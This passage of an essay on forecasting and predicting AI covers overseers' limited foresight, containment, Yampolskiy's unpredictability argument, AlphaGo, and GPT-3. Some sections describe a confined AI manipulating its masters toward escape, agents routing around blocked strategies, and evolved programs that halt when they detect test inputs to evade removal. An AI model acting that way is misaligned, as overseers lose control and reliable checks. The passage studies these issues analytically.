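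In a toy model, a problem has 1,000 possible solutions. The overseers think of 20 of them, while the system examines all 1,000 and picks the best. If every solution is equally likely to be the best, the overseers will have thought of the system's choice 2% of the time, and it will surprise them the other 98%.

But people do not list options at random. They start with those that look most promising, and their judgement is usually worth something. Let *r* be an option's place in their order, so that *r* = 1 is the option they consider most promising. If the chance of being the best is proportional to 1/*r*, the second option is half as likely to be the best as the first, and the third is a third as likely. The chance that the best option is among the first 20 is then

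(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 3.60/7.49 ≈ 48%.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the chance falls with rank, that is, on how good the overseers' judgement is.

| Chance that an option is the best | Best option is among 20 listed | Best option is among 100 listed |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every option | 2% | 10% |
| Proportional to 1/√*r* | 12% | 30% |
| Proportional to 1/*r* | 48% | 69% |
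| Proportional to 1/*r*² | 97% | 99% |

Better judgement helps overseers more than a longer list does. Overseers whose judgement follows the 1/*r*² rule (the last row) do better with a list of 20 options than those who follow the 1/*r* rule (the row above) do with a list of 100. They also lose almost nothing when there are a million possible options instead of a thousand. Their list of 20 still contains the best option 97% of the time, compared with only 25% under the 1/*r* rule.

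Even a 97% success rate allows surprises if the system works on many problems. If the problems are independent, the chance of at least one surprise is about 26% over ten problems and 95% over a hundred.

In this model, surprises can also be frequent without being large. Suppose the overseers' 20 options are no better than a random sample, and the values of all the options are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of 20 is then worth about 95 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 99.9. The overseers miss the best option 98% of the time but lose only about 5% of the value.

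Other distributions of value give very different results. If the number of options that reach a given value halves with each additional point, the best of 1,000 options is worth about twice as much as the best of 20. If the number halves with each doubling of value, the best of 1,000 is typically worth about fifty times as much. The chance of a surprise is 98% in all of these cases.

Nobody knows which distribution describes most real problems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out three possible answers for machines that improve themselves. In the least dramatic, an "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, because the easy discoveries run out quickly. Even millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. In the middle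 case, economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. In the most dramatic, a machine rapidly makes itself far more intelligent.

In this model, overseers who judge a system by the best option on their own list will sometimes expect too little of it and never too much, which is one reason people might underestimate AI. But this holds only if the system examines every option and judges them correctly. If it examines just ten, or often mistakes a bad option for a good one, the overseers may expect too much.

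### Recognising a good idea

Overseers do not need to think of everything themselves if they can check what the system proposes, which is often much easier. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. If every problem were like this, overseers could always tell whether a system's ideas were good, however often those ideas surprised them.

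Chess moves are harder to check. A weaker player cannot tell whether Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice is sound just by looking at the board, because that depends on all the ways the game could continue. Checking that a move is the best available can be nearly as hard as finding it.

Checking is hardest in what Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability, where the agent uses facts that its observers do not know, so they would not recognise its solution as good even if they saw it in advance. *Strong uncontainability*, another reference article, gives the example of someone in the 10th century who wants to cool a house. They might think of diverting a stream through the living room. But if they were shown an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they would not know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure or how electricity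 can drive a motor.

In the example, the householder could check the idea by having someone explain the physics or by switching the machine on and feeling the cold air. Yudkowsky's definition deliberately excludes both, since it concerns what observers would recognise before a trial or an explanation. How much strong uncontainability matters in practice therefore depends on whether a safe trial is possible and whether there is time for an explanation. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence might have methods that nobody could explain to people even afterwards, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

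A trial also reveals only the effects that people know to look for. For much of the 20th century, air conditioners used gases that damage the ozone layer when they leak. A person from the 10th century could have confirmed that the room was cooler but could not have discovered the damage, which even the manufacturers did not know about for decades.

Wiener worried mainly that a machine could finish its task long before people understood how it did it, so their criticism would come too late to prevent any harm. He accepted that they might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does.

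### Limits set by physics and chaos

No system, however clever, can do what is physically impossible. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely, and know why they hold, so they can be confident that no agent will find a way. The article also offers a weaker argument against faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why people see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large universe, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

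Chaos sets a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. Even an agent vastly more intelligent than any meteorologist could be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

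These limits rule out some achievements, but people may not have thought of everything that remains possible. Air conditioners obey the laws of physics, yet they would have surprised people in the 10th century, as would most 20th-century inventions. An agent can also get around some of the problems of chaos. An autopilot cannot predict every gust of wind, but it can keep an aircraft level by correcting for each one as it comes.

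The limits do refute the claim that a world with superintelligence would be completely unknowable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two early replies to Vinge that make this point. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with the outcomes that the laws of physics exclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Unlike Nielsen's approach, Bostrom's prediction depends on assumptions about what the superintelligence would want.

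### Constraints that need no list of moves

We can know that Deep Blue's bishops will stay on squares of their own colour without foreseeing its moves, because the rules guarantee this for every possible move. Overseers could try to constrain a smarter system in the same way, by limiting what it can affect instead of listing what it might do. For example, a bank can refuse every payment above a set limit, however ingenious the system's reasons for making it.

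Such a constraint is only as good as the overseers' knowledge of the ways around it. The rules of chess cover every possible move, but a spending limit does not stop a system from persuading someone else to pay. Vinge thought confinement was impractical for this reason. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each minute of the masters' time would give the prisoner almost two years to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

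Banning particular strategies is weaker still. Arbital argues that if overseers block one strategy, a capable agent that still has the same goal will tend to use the nearest unblocked one. In the toy model, removing the 20 listed options leaves the system with 980 that nobody has examined.

Vinge's prisoner can try to influence the masters by talking to them. *Strong uncontainability* discusses how confident anyone could reasonably be that a system is contained if it has no such rich channel to the outside world, and suggests 20% and 80% as possible answers without choosing between them. The argument from chess cannot settle this large difference, because it takes the available moves as given and concerns only the choice among them.

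Mathematics does not show that such constraints must fail either. A 2021 proof established that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe to run. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators because they only need to be sure about the ones they build.

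### Smarter at what?

The argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that one agent can have more of than another. Chess skill is close to this, because one rating predicts most results fairly well. But in general, a system may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. A reader of *Advanced agent properties* objected that Yudkowsky seemed to switch between such uneven systems and extremely powerful ones. The reader thought controls should work across a wide range of abilities.

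The four-step argument still holds if "smarter" means "better at this task", since none of its premises mentions general intelligence. But a system with uneven abilities is harder to reason about than Deep Blue. Its overseers cannot predict all its actions on tasks where it is strong. If they don't know how strong it is at a task, they may also be unable to predict that it will succeed, even though under Vingean uncertainty overseers can normally predict the result.

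Vinge made a related distinction between two ways of being smarter. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but much faster, whereas a "strongly superhuman" one thinks better in some deeper way. He doubted that speed alone could produce the second kind, and asked whether a dog's mind running for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. People could eventually follow the reasoning of a system that was only faster than they are, but more time would not help them foresee what a system would do if it surpassed them as people surpass dogs.

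Zhu found a general factor across AI benchmarks, which describes how AI models differ from one another. It does not settle whether there is a single scale, because a model could lead all others on every test and still be much worse than people at some of them.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made a much broader claim about unpredictability, which he defines as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

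This is the chess argument applied to every kind of decision, and it has the same limits. The proof shows at most that people cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. It doesn't establish how many they will get wrong or whether those mistakes will matter. It also doesn't account for time and tools. Someone could predict the system's decisions, without becoming any smarter, by running an identical copy on the same inputs.

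People can predict some of a system's decisions without being as intelligent as the system. If engineers built a superintelligence that reliably stopped when anyone pressed a button, people could predict that it would stop without being superintelligent themselves. The proof does not rule out such a system, though whether anyone can build one is a separate question.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict what such systems will do better than chance, and that they can often predict overall behaviour without knowing the steps. But he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof, because a system is safe if none of its possible actions leads to an unacceptable result, and people can sometimes know this without knowing which action it will choose. His conclusion would need a further argument that no one can guarantee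 safety in this way.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple procedure can predict whether a highly intelligent system would cause harm. They assume that no intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If such a procedure existed, the system could run it on itself and learn its own decision in advance, which the assumption rules out.

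They admit they have no proof of the assumption, and it is less plausible for some decisions than for others. Most people could say in advance, with great confidence if not certainty, that no amount of reflection will lead them to poison a neighbour tonight. The argument also applies only to methods that predict what the system will decide, so it does not apply to a barrier that works whatever the system decides.

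### Whether unpredictability means danger

Much unpredictable behavior is harmless or welcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will arrive because he knows his friend wants to get him there and is familiar with the route. A better driver might take even more surprising turns and arrive sooner. If the friend wanted to rob him, the turns would be just as hard to predict, but the friend's skill would be alarming.

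Whether an unpredictable system is dangerous therefore depends largely on its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers do not write goals into modern AI systems. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the system may learn an unintended goal that produced the same behaviour.

They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It does this perfectly, but when given red paint outside the labyrinth, it starts painting the ground. It had learned to seek red ground, which in the labyrinth led to the same behavior as seeking the square. The passenger in Yudkowsky's example knows the destination but not the route, whereas the robot's trainers knew neither the goal it had learned nor how it would pursue it.

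### Why the argument gives no dates

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the 20th century, and he was wrong. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

The argument about prediction doesn't imply either date, and it would be just as sound if the first superhuman system arrived in 2300 or never. It also doesn't establish how large any particular surprise will be, because that depends on how much better the unlisted options are.

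It also does not explain the low forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad, which were about the pace of research, not what a smarter system would do. Someone who knew in advance how strong the models of 2025 would be could have predicted the medal without being able to solve any of the problems.

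## 2012 to 2019: Go, self-driving cars and radiology

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, years before some experts thought a computer could. In the second game it played a move that professionals took for a mistake. The same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that AlphaGo relied on, said that people should stop training radiologists, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The experts' forecasts about Go were too pessimistic, while Hinton's and Ford's were too optimistic, although all of them concerned deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples.

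### When a computer would win at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Deep Blue's method works badly in Go because a player often has more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and the value of a stone depends so much on the other stones that no simple formula can score a position.

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, the New York Times printed the opinion that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*. Players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, were less pessimistic and gave a 60% chance of a computer Go champion before 2020, according to Finney (1997) in *Re: Computers and games*. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted a champion-level machine within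 ten years. He was right about the date but wrong to expect that brute-force search would be enough.

The researcher John Tromp bet $1,000 in 1997 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match of Go before 2011, according to computer-go.info, a website that tracks Go programs. Tromp, who played at about the lowest expert grade for amateurs, won 4–0 in 2010, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts. In January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline, he lost a rematch 3–1 to a newer program, Zen, according to a forum thread, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012).

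By 2014 experts disagreed widely about when a computer would beat the best Go players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it might take another ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built game-playing programs for decades, thought a win might come soon, though he says in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014) that ten years earlier he had not expected one in his lifetime. In 2015 the poker-AI researcher Michael Bowling predicted that it would take five years at most, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion. The common claim that experts thought Go was a decade away therefore rests on a few remarks, the best known being Coulom's.

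### Would the trend have done better?

Progress in Go can be measured in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player starts with on the board. One stone makes up for roughly one amateur grade, or dan. Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the best programs had gained about one stone a year, though the gains were uneven. In one yearly contest against young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and at another point it did not fall for three years.

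In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat a top professional, Yoda Norimoto, with a handicap of four stones. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top professional as 9 dan and a handicap of *n* stones as worth *n* − ½ dan, which puts Crazy Stone at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan. At a gain of one stone a year, a program would have closed the gap in three and a half years, by the autumn of 2017. Coulom's forecast of ten years implied that progress would slow to about a third of a stone a year, but AlphaGo closed the gap in two years.

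Coulom had some reason to expect a slowdown. Zen had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and Crazy Stone had done the same in 2013, according to Wikipedia, so these matches showed no improvement in two years. Still, extrapolating from several starting points gave better answers than his guess. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and got 2015, one year too early.

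The trend's accuracy was partly luck, because AlphaGo did not continue it. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs, and at one event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops. Google's AI company DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and ran it on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for its first match against a professional. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo on its smallest tested hardware would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Anyone forecasting Go in 2014 needed to predict a company's spending as well as the rate of technical progress. Brundage mentions that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo appeared agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

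### How AlphaGo chose its moves

From 2006 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program evaluates a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting how many it wins, instead of scoring the position with a formula. If it wins 73% of the random games after move A and 54% after move B, move A looks better. The program explores the promising moves more deeply as the results come in.

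AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network estimates how likely a strong human is to play each possible move. It learned from around 30 million moves in 160,000 games by strong amateurs, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind then had versions of the network play each other and adjusted them to favour moves that led to wins. The value network learned from millions of these self-play games to estimate which player would win from a given position.

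The search combines the two. It starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of times the search has tried this move, *T* is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and *c* is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game, then updates *Q* for every move on the path to that position. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

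The second part of the formula sends the search first to moves a strong human would consider. But it grows slowly for any move the search has passed over, so the search eventually tries unlikely moves too.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and it won all but one of 500 games against other programs, as Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo*. One researcher quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) now thought superhuman play was quite likely within reach. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Google published a statement in which Lee said he was confident that he would win. Brundage extended a graph of AlphaGo's strength against its hardware and gave the program a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo won 4–1, which Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* calls a rout.

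A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

### Move 37

Early in the match against Lee, the professional commentator Michael Redmond said he hoped a program might one day come up with something brand new, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* (2016). On move 37 of game two, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players generally avoided this move so early in the game because it lets the opponent build solid territory along the side. Redmond called it very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui said he had never seen a human play it, then called it beautiful.

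DeepMind's David Silver later looked up the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play there, which was one in ten thousand. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were empty, so the estimate was about thirty times lower than the chance of picking that point at random.

AlphaGo could still find the move because its search can override that estimate. Suppose *c* is 5 and the search has not yet tried a move with a probability of 0.0001. After 100 tries of other moves, the second part of the formula is only 0.005, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win. After 100,000 tries it is 0.16, which may be enough for the search to try the move. If the positions that follow look good, the search keeps returning to the move because its *Q* is high.

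Every professional watching knew that AlphaGo's move was possible, but they had ranked it so low that they did not seriously consider it. In the toy model of 1,000 options, this is a case where people's judgement was worse than chance at finding the system's choice. In a clear example of Vingean uncertainty, AlphaGo's makers had good grounds to expect it to win but could not have named the move either. One of them said that they had "no idea what moves" it would come up with.

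Professional players could understand the move once they had seen it. They already had the concepts they needed, unlike the 10th-century householder with the air conditioner. The stone gave up territory at the side for influence over the centre, and it helped AlphaGo's other stones later in the game. Lee said afterwards that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

Professionals took longer to learn to play like AlphaGo. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes data showing that their moves improved in the years after the match. The researchers Shin, Kim and Kim attribute some of the improvement to Leela Zero, a free program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods, because players could see the reasoning behind its moves, whereas AlphaGo had shown them only the moves.

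### Solutions that nobody meant

AlphaGo found an unexpected way to do what its makers wanted, but other search programs have found ways to score highly without doing what was intended. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand stories of this from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make many random variations of a design, keep the ones that score best, and vary those again.

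In the early 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, so he scored them on how fast they moved across the ground. Some of the winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling covers ground quickly in a short test, and the score didn't require the creatures to keep moving afterward.

Westley Weimer's team used evolution to repair faulty software. One program was supposed to sort lists, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. The "repaired" version returned an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

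Charles Ofria studied populations of small computer programs that copied themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population soon consisted of programs that copied themselves quickly in the main environment but not at all in the test, because mutants that happened to halt when given the test's distinctive inputs had survived.

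Practitioners contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. Each loophole is obvious in hindsight, and the algorithms found it because they tried thousands of designs without ruling out those a person would consider senseless. Such results can lead observers to underestimate or overestimate a system. Sims had not foreseen the falling towers, but anyone who saw only their scores would have thought the creatures could walk.

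### An amateur who beats the best programs

After game two, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo's games seemed to look even to human players until AlphaGo won. He later added a note that game four had partly invalidated this (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). Lee won that game with a move that AlphaGo's network had also given a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo replied badly, and its position collapsed.

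Later programs became much stronger than AlphaGo had been in 2016, but they had a worse weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, a free program that top professionals normally cannot defeat. It found a trick that people could copy. The attacker builds a small living group, lures the opposing program into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. The opposing program treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. In one published game, the human had loosely surrounded the ring by move 133 and captured it at move 237, so the program had about fifty turns to respond.

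One of the team, Kellin Pelrine, used the trick to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also won a game after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur rank, according to TheArticle's *Can this be true?*. The Elo formula would give him almost no chance against such a program, but a rating summarises past games against opponents who play normally, and those games hardly ever contained this kind of ring.

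KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a retrained attacker could still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. After further defensive training, another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions for each move. The attackers won less often than against the undefended program, so the training had helped, but people find all of the positions involved easy to play correctly.

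A Go program can therefore play far better than any human in ordinary games and far worse than a competent amateur in a few unusual ones. Someone who knew only its record against professionals would underestimate it before the match and overestimate its reliability afterwards. Such a failure in Go only loses a game, but the forecasts about cars and hospitals concerned work where rare failures injure people.

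### Forecasts that expected too much

Brundage, who had thought Coulom too pessimistic about Go, later expected too much progress in other areas. In early 2017 he published forecasts for the year, each with a stated confidence, and scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). Of the eleven he could settle, seven came true and four failed, and in all four failures he had expected more progress than there was. He had given a 70% chance to superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires long exploration, and 60% to AI essentially solving speech recognition. His forecasts for average Atari scores, which he made by extending a graph, came true, but only because researchers used far more computing power than before. Brundage thought he had done worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was fashionable.

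Hinton, a more eminent expert, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. In a projection published in 2025, the supply grows by another 25.7% by 2055 and the shortage continues.

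Judged by headcount, Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 or 2022, so stopping then would have made the shortage worse. But the prediction he put a date on was about AI's ability, which headcount doesn't measure, and on some narrow tasks he was roughly right. By 2020 deep-learning systems had matched or beaten radiologists at finding breast cancer in sets of mammograms, and by 2025 American regulators had authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology.

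A radiologist does much more than any of those products. Radiologists check each scan for many possible conditions, including rare ones, compare it with earlier scans, advise other doctors and perform procedures such as biopsies. Systems that did well on one hospital's images also sometimes did worse on another's. If Hinton's forecast is taken to cover all of a radiologist's work by 2021, it was wrong about what AI would be able to do. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

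Even a system that read every scan better than radiologists would not immediately have reduced their number. Hospitals have to buy the system and fit it into their work, and someone has to accept legal responsibility for the diagnosis. If reading scans becomes cheaper, doctors may also order more scans.

### Driverless cars

Companies made firmer promises about cars than Hinton had about radiology, often with a product and a year.

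| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| General Motors, 2017: a large-scale robotaxi service in cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless public rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
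| Ford, 2016: large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals, for ride services | 2021 | Ford never launched the car, and closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

These companies were making predictions about a technology that already existed. By the time Brin spoke, Google's test cars had driven about 300,000 miles under computer control, with people ready to take over. The cars could handle most roads most of the time, but a taxi service needs a car that almost never makes a serious mistake.

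Human drivers set a high standard. In 2013 Americans drove about 100 million miles for every 1.09 road deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 how far a driverless fleet would have to go, without a single death, to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is *e*^(−λ*m*). This falls to 5% when λ*m* is about 3, so the distance needed is

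*m* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol and people rightly called the match a triumph, but few people would ride in a car that failed on even one trip in a thousand.

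Regulation delayed some services, but it is hard to count as a separate forecasting mistake. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. The legal trouble followed from a failure in a rare situation and from how people at Cruise handled it. Ford closed its venture for commercial reasons, concluding that profitable self-driving cars in large numbers were still a long way off.

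Waymo has since shown that cars can drive themselves. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference in how often they occur. In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Brin's prediction of when the public could first ride in such a car was about three years too early. Adoption is much further behind. Waymo ended 2025 with roughly 2,500 cars, while the United States had more than 280 million registered vehicles.

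## 2020 to 2023: language models with abilities nobody had predicted

While driverless cars were arriving years later than promised, programs trained only to predict text began to translate, do arithmetic and write software, which some specialists had argued such programs could never do. The researchers who built them could predict roughly how far the average error would fall as the programs grew larger, but not which abilities they would gain.

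### From predicting text to doing sums

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to give the actual next token a higher probability. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

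Nobody trained the network specifically to translate or do arithmetic, but both skills help it predict text. If a web page gives a sentence in French and then in English, a network that can translate will predict the English better. A network that can add will give a high probability to "124" after "48 plus 76 is", while one that has learned only that a number comes next will spread the probability over many numbers. The web also contains a lot of computer code with comments describing what it does, so the ability to turn a description into a program helps too.

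Training doesn't guarantee any of these skills, because a network can also reduce its error by getting better at spelling, grammar or common phrases. But a network can learn skills that nobody intended. OpenAI had filtered the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to keep only English. About ten megabytes of French remained, and the model could translate a little between the two languages.

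### What specialists had expected

Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* that most people in AI at the time assumed programmers would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. By 2018 Geoffrey Hinton was telling audiences that it worked much better to put in no linguistic knowledge and let the system learn it from text.

Many researchers still doubted how much models could learn from text alone. In April 2020, a month before OpenAI published its results, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that learning language also requires perception, action and social contact. They wrote in the first version that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". One piece of evidence was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which doubling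 model size had recently raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points, to 68%.

GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA, or 86% after seeing some worked examples. In an October revision, Bisk and colleagues called the 8-point gain over the previous best model impressive but wrote that returns were still quickly diminishing. Their own figures suggest otherwise. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous best model, or 3.4 doublings, so it gained about 2.4 points per doubling even without the examples. The comparison is rough because the models differed in more than size, and the paper's larger argument about perception and action does not depend on LAMBADA.

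Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning. This is hard to test, since a critic can always say that a model passed an exam without understanding it. As a concrete example, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got five wrong answers, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers.

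Not everyone was surprised. Brown and colleagues had built GPT-3 to test their hunch that larger models would be much better at picking up tasks from a prompt, and they were right. But according to Planned Obsolescence, Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher and co-author of *Experience Grounds Language*, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by the leap that systems like ChatGPT represented.

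### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt might list several English words, each followed by an arrow and its French translation, and end with a new English word and an arrow. The most likely continuation is the French for that word. The model's parameters do not change, so it keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

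"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with an instruction and one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On a scale that measures overlap with human translations, GPT-3 scored 21.2 in French-to-English translation with an instruction alone, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. The best earlier system trained without paired sentences had scored 34.9. GPT-3 was worse than such systems at translating into French, probably because 93% of the words in its training data were English.

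On LAMBADA, adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by about 10%. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that examples hurt performance.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. If it only recognises the task, users who write a prompt are discovering an ability the model already had.

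### Scaling laws

Researchers use a model's loss to measure how well it predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for 0.05. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss follows simple formulas:

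*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *C* is the amount of computation used, in days of running at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each formula holds as long as neither of the other two quantities is the bottleneck. The large constants depend on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so the exponents matter more.

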